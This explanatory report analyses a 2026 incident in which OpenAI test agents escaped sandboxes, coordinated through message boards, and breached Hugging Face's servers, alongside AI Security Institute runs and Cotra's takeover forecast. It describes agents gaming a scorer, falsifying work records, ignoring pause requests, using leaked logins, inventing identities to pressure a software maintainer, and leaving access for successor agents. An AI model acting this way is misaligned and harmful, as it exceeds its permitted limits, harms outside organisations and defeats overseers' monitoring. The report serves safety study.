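The largest incident started inside OpenAI in May and reached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in July. OpenAI describes it in the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The main outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, though they accepted free use of an OpenAI model for the analysis.

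On 8 May, during training, an agent needed files from the internet to complete a spreadsheet, but its sandbox blocked internet access. The agent tried to get out through a shared service that supplied agents with software. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note there asking other agents for it. More agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had used the service to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes.

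OpenAI missed several chances to stop this. One team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy use of the service made it fail. OpenAI then fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which erased the messages. The leaders dealing with the failure didn't realise how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

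### What the agents did in July

The main test was ExploitGym, in which an agent must exploit a known vulnerability in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 95% of those that took part in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

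Many of the tasks may have been impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. On 8 July, an agent stuck on an impossible task set up a new message board and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

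The agents soon found a way to work out the flag for any task without using the vulnerability. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that a scorer would examine the record of their work and reject any flag they had found this way. They spent days trying to fool this check, but OpenAI's scorer didn't perform it, so the effort did not raise their scores.

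Some agents thought that Hugging Face might hold information about the scorer. On 10 July, one agent found working login details that Hugging Face users had exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board. The next day, agents got into the company's servers, and about 700 eventually joined the attack. In under 13 hours, they went from running commands in one small part of Hugging Face's systems to having administrative access across several groups of machines.

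Most of the agents stopped early on 12 July, apparently because some outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July and disclosed the attack three days later. OpenAI didn't connect it with its own agents until 20 July.

Wijk and colleagues used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Getting access to the scorer or information about it was mentioned by 97 agents and was the main motive for about 60. Another 30 or so mainly wanted to find solutions or records of other agents' attempts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate, because a record of an earlier attempt might show both a solution and how the scorer had treated it. In either case, the agents wanted to pass a test. A Hugging Face employee quoted by Fortune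 (2026) thought that the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious.

### Which abilities appeared

Most of what the agents did combined abilities that somebody pays for with others that nobody had asked for.

| Ability | What happened | Had anyone asked for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination without a human manager | Hundreds of agents divided up the work and shared results | OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate, but through an official tool and on shared tasks |
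| Gaining access and resources | Agents ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and used another company's computing service | Customers pay for hacking only within an agreed scope |
| Concealment from automated checks | About 7% of the agents' records contained false entries | No |
| Concealment from people | Rare and weak | No |
| Lasting survival against a determined effort to remove them | Not shown | No |
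| Long-term power-seeking (an inclination) | Not seen | No |

The coordination was the most surprising part. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments, and the agents that took them often passed some of the work on. Agents set up personal mailboxes and rules for vetoing risky actions. After one agent accidentally posed as another, they added digital signatures. But some agents ignored requests to pause, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan.

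Agents with little working time left also ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but could teach the other agents about the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability could not have reached, even with much more time. OpenAI had trained these agents to work together on one task, so giving up their own tasks to help unrelated agents went well beyond the collaboration OpenAI had asked for.

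The evidence on concealment is less clear. At least a fifth of the agents showed an interest in tampering with the records of their work, and nearly a hundred succeeded in making small false entries. Wijk and colleagues found only entries that were obvious tests of the method, but they might have missed subtler ones. OpenAI reports that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors see. That report is hard to reconcile with the false entries in records that OpenAI gave the investigators, unless the two accounts refer to different logs.

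The agents were trying to deceive an automated scorer. They also often looked for ways around automated security checks but seldom considered how to hide from people, and many wrote openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. Hiding from an investigator requires predicting what that person will look for, in addition to the technical skill of altering a record. The agents made a serious mistake even in predicting the scorer, although they had a paper to study. This fits METR's earlier finding that agents were weaker at stealth than at engineering.

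### Access that outlasted the agents

The agents did little to keep themselves running, but some of what they had gained remained after they stopped. The agent that started the July message board passed its notes to a successor with a much larger working budget. On 19 July, agents running on a different unreleased model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to OpenAI's software service.

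A group of agents might therefore outlast any of its members. This could make a rogue deployment harder to remove, because stopping every agent would not be enough if later agents could find the notes and passwords. But OpenAI kept supplying new agents by running more tests, so the group never had to obtain its own computing power or start replacements against OpenAI's wishes.

The agents also faced no determined opposition inside OpenAI until 20 July. Within hours of the investigation that day, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled the storage that the agents used for messages. Five days later, OpenAI stopped all use of the research model. The agents had worked for 11 days, from 8 to 19 July, before an alert led to a full investigation, but that partly reflects weak monitoring. OpenAI had not applied its monitors of written reasoning to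 these tests. After trying them later, it concluded that they would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face.

OpenAI had started the agents and knew they were running but did not know what they were doing, so the incident was not quite a rogue deployment.

Many of the agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, yet few stopped. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that tried. One agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of a private dataset, and another vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means manipulating people to get access.

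Instructions and surrounding software can greatly affect such inclinations. In a test it created after the incident, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and general instructions, which would not make it any less able to break in.

### Other attacks during tests

Other developers and the AI Security Institute reported similar behaviour. Understanding AI's *Labs are struggling to keep frontier models under control* reports that Anthropic disclosed three past attacks by Claude models on other organisations' systems, and that Meta disclosed one by its own model a few days later. Nobody had asked for these attacks. The article adds that many of the attacks disclosed that summer came from models with their usual cybersecurity safeguards turned off.

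The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) provides better evidence of deception aimed at people. It covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models in July. The Institute had given the agents internet access and turned off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
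|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Most of these 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. The agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code, and the Institute found no resulting harm.

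This agent modelled human opponents and changed its behaviour in response to their suspicion, which the Hugging Face agents hardly did. It didn't do this very well, since the maintainer wasn't persuaded and the Institute's security staff noticed the activity. The Institute is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no permitted solution, although agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had what they needed to solve it properly. As OpenAI points out in its account of Sol's two actions, nobody had told the agents what they were allowed to do with their internet access.

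Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) describes a different kind of deception. OpenAI agents were using an old German-language wiki as a message board, and in May some began making edits under a name that imitated one of the site's administrators. Nobody knows why, and it is unclear whether it helped them.

The Institute later ran simulations to test whether AI models would attack software projects without being asked. GPT-6 Astra did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. The increase could come from greater skill, greater willingness or both.

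Other tests give mixed results on the models' willingness to overstep limits. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that, in a test by OpenAI, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* cites another Institute evaluation, in which Astra carried out malicious actions in up to 12% of cases when it was unclear whether the task allowed internet use. Astra may follow clear limits better than Sol but take more liberties when the limits are unclear. These rates are therefore a poor measure of how much Astra's ability improved.

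### Whether developers trained this by accident

Developers may have trained these abilities directly, flawed training tasks may have rewarded them by accident, or the abilities may have carried over from other training. OpenAI's account contains evidence for all three explanations.

Direct training probably explains much of the persistence and some of the teamwork, since OpenAI had trained the research model for both. In the ExploitGym runs, agents were more likely to join the message board the more they reasoned, and harder tasks could also increase that likelihood. Persistence is valuable in paid work, but an agent that keeps trying after every permitted method has failed can only try forbidden ones.

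RL may train abilities by accident, because it can reward rule-breaking that nobody notices. Understanding AI suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may have unintentionally made their models better at hacking, because RL creates incentives to misbehave.

OpenAI found that in one training task, where an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, the agent used a security flaw to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Another agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the site offered no way to do so. The agent took control of the machine and changed the time, and OpenAI's training rewarded that too. Over one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed their surroundings in forbidden ways more and more often.

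The agents in these incidents had not been given hacking tasks, and the first attempt to get out of the sandbox came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. Ordinary work turned into hacking practice when the task was broken or the necessary tools were missing. OpenAI tries to fix such tasks, but it trains at such a large scale that some remain. If other developers have the same problem, training for work that customers pay for will regularly include some unintended practice at getting around controls.

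Customers were therefore not paying for the ability to break out of a sandbox, but training rewarded it. This counts as by-product improvement because OpenAI was trying to train something else. The incident does not show that an ability can improve when no training task rewards it.

OpenAI believes that the unauthorised messages began as carry-over from training with the official collaboration tool, and that later rewards reinforced the habit. During one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, became much more common. The research model had also trained while the first message board existed, so by July it may have had direct practice.

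The explanations lead to different forecasts. If accidental rewards mainly caused the abilities, repairing tasks and checking how agents reach their answers should reduce the problem. OpenAI is now rewarding models for recognising broken tasks and stopping safely. If the abilities carried over from useful work, better tasks might change what agents choose to do but would leave much of the underlying skill. Even repairing every task would not remove hacking ability, because customers want it for security testing.

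Other developers' models have cheated too. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model in the Institute's cyber evaluations cheated at least occasionally, including Sol in 12.6% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. A single faulty dataset at OpenAI is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Several companies may have accidentally rewarded cheating, or it may be a more general effect of training capable agents.

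### What the investigators could not establish

The outside investigation cannot establish what caused the agents' behaviour, because its agreed scope excluded how that behaviour arose in training. The scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model themselves, and OpenAI removed some information about the model's training from their published account.

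The three investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long. Sol was one of the two models in the attack. The investigators warn that it made errors, often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and might have exaggerated how impressive or well coordinated they were. They also could not rule out that Sol had deliberately deceived them. The broad facts have better support, because OpenAI's security evidence and Hugging Face's records also document the attack.

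OpenAI's evidence on training has a different weakness, because it shows how often agents probed or communicated, which reflects inclination as much as ability. A stronger test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the broken tasks and one without, and then tell both to escape from the same sandbox. If both tried and the copy trained with the broken tasks did better, that would show the tasks had improved its ability.

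The Institute describes the Mythos 5 agent's deception as a by-product of pursuing its task. That explains why the agent used deception in that run, but not how it had learned to invent identities and respond to suspicion. It could have learned this from text about fraud, from training in persuasion or from tasks that accidentally rewarded deception.

### How close the agents came to a takeover

According to Techdirt, Cotra began her investigation expecting to find that a few agents had left their sandboxes separately, exchanged occasional notes and looked for answers. The number of agents, the volume of messages and the effort to undermine the scorer surprised her, as did the agents' willingness to make sacrifices for each other and their attempts to alter records.

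Cotra, speaking for herself and not for METR or her fellow investigators, said the incident felt more than halfway from the cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover starting inside an AI company. She thought agents could probably establish a lasting, covert deployment inside such a company within another six months. They might then weaken its monitoring, bring newer models into the group and gain control as people handed over more of the company's work.

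"Halfway" has no agreed scale. Cotra was comparing the group's size, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness, and much of this concerns what the agents were inclined to do rather than what they were able to do. The remaining half includes staying hidden from people who are searching, which these agents neither achieved nor seriously attempted. Cotra thinks they could easily have been sneakier if they had tried to fool people. This is plausible for altering records, since the same methods could mislead a human reader, but less so for the operation as a whole, which had already overloaded a server and set off security alerts.

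The joint report that Greenblatt worked on for Redwood concludes that the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, but it does not present Cotra's forecast as Redwood's view. Its evidence supports her surprise at the agents' coordination better than it supports her estimate of how little time remains.

Glyn Moody, writing in Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" because it makes agents sound like people and hides important issues. The word does suggest a rebellion, when these agents were trying to pass a test OpenAI had given them. But his objection is about how people describe the agents' motives, and a system with no wish for power can still take over servers if doing so seems useful for its task. Moody also takes the incidents seriously.

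The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors security threats, argued in *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* that OpenAI had deliberately removed the safeguards, that the methods were familiar to security specialists, and that companies can benefit from stories about how powerful their products are. It therefore advised readers to treat OpenAI's account as marketing until someone corroborated it.

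SANS was responding to the first disclosures in July. The investigation by Wijk and colleagues has since answered much of the concern about marketing, although OpenAI controlled their access and could remove confidential details. SANS also accepted that the agents' autonomy was new. Familiar methods are not very reassuring if agents can combine them without help, and OpenAI's agents also found several previously unknown flaws.

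The fact that safeguards were missing is still a good reason not to expect the same behaviour from an ordinary customer's agent. It is less reassuring about takeover, because developers test their most capable models internally before customers can use them, sometimes with safeguards off. A covert deployment could start during such a test. OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as Sol in training or testing, but this protection works only if the models keep writing down what they plan to do.
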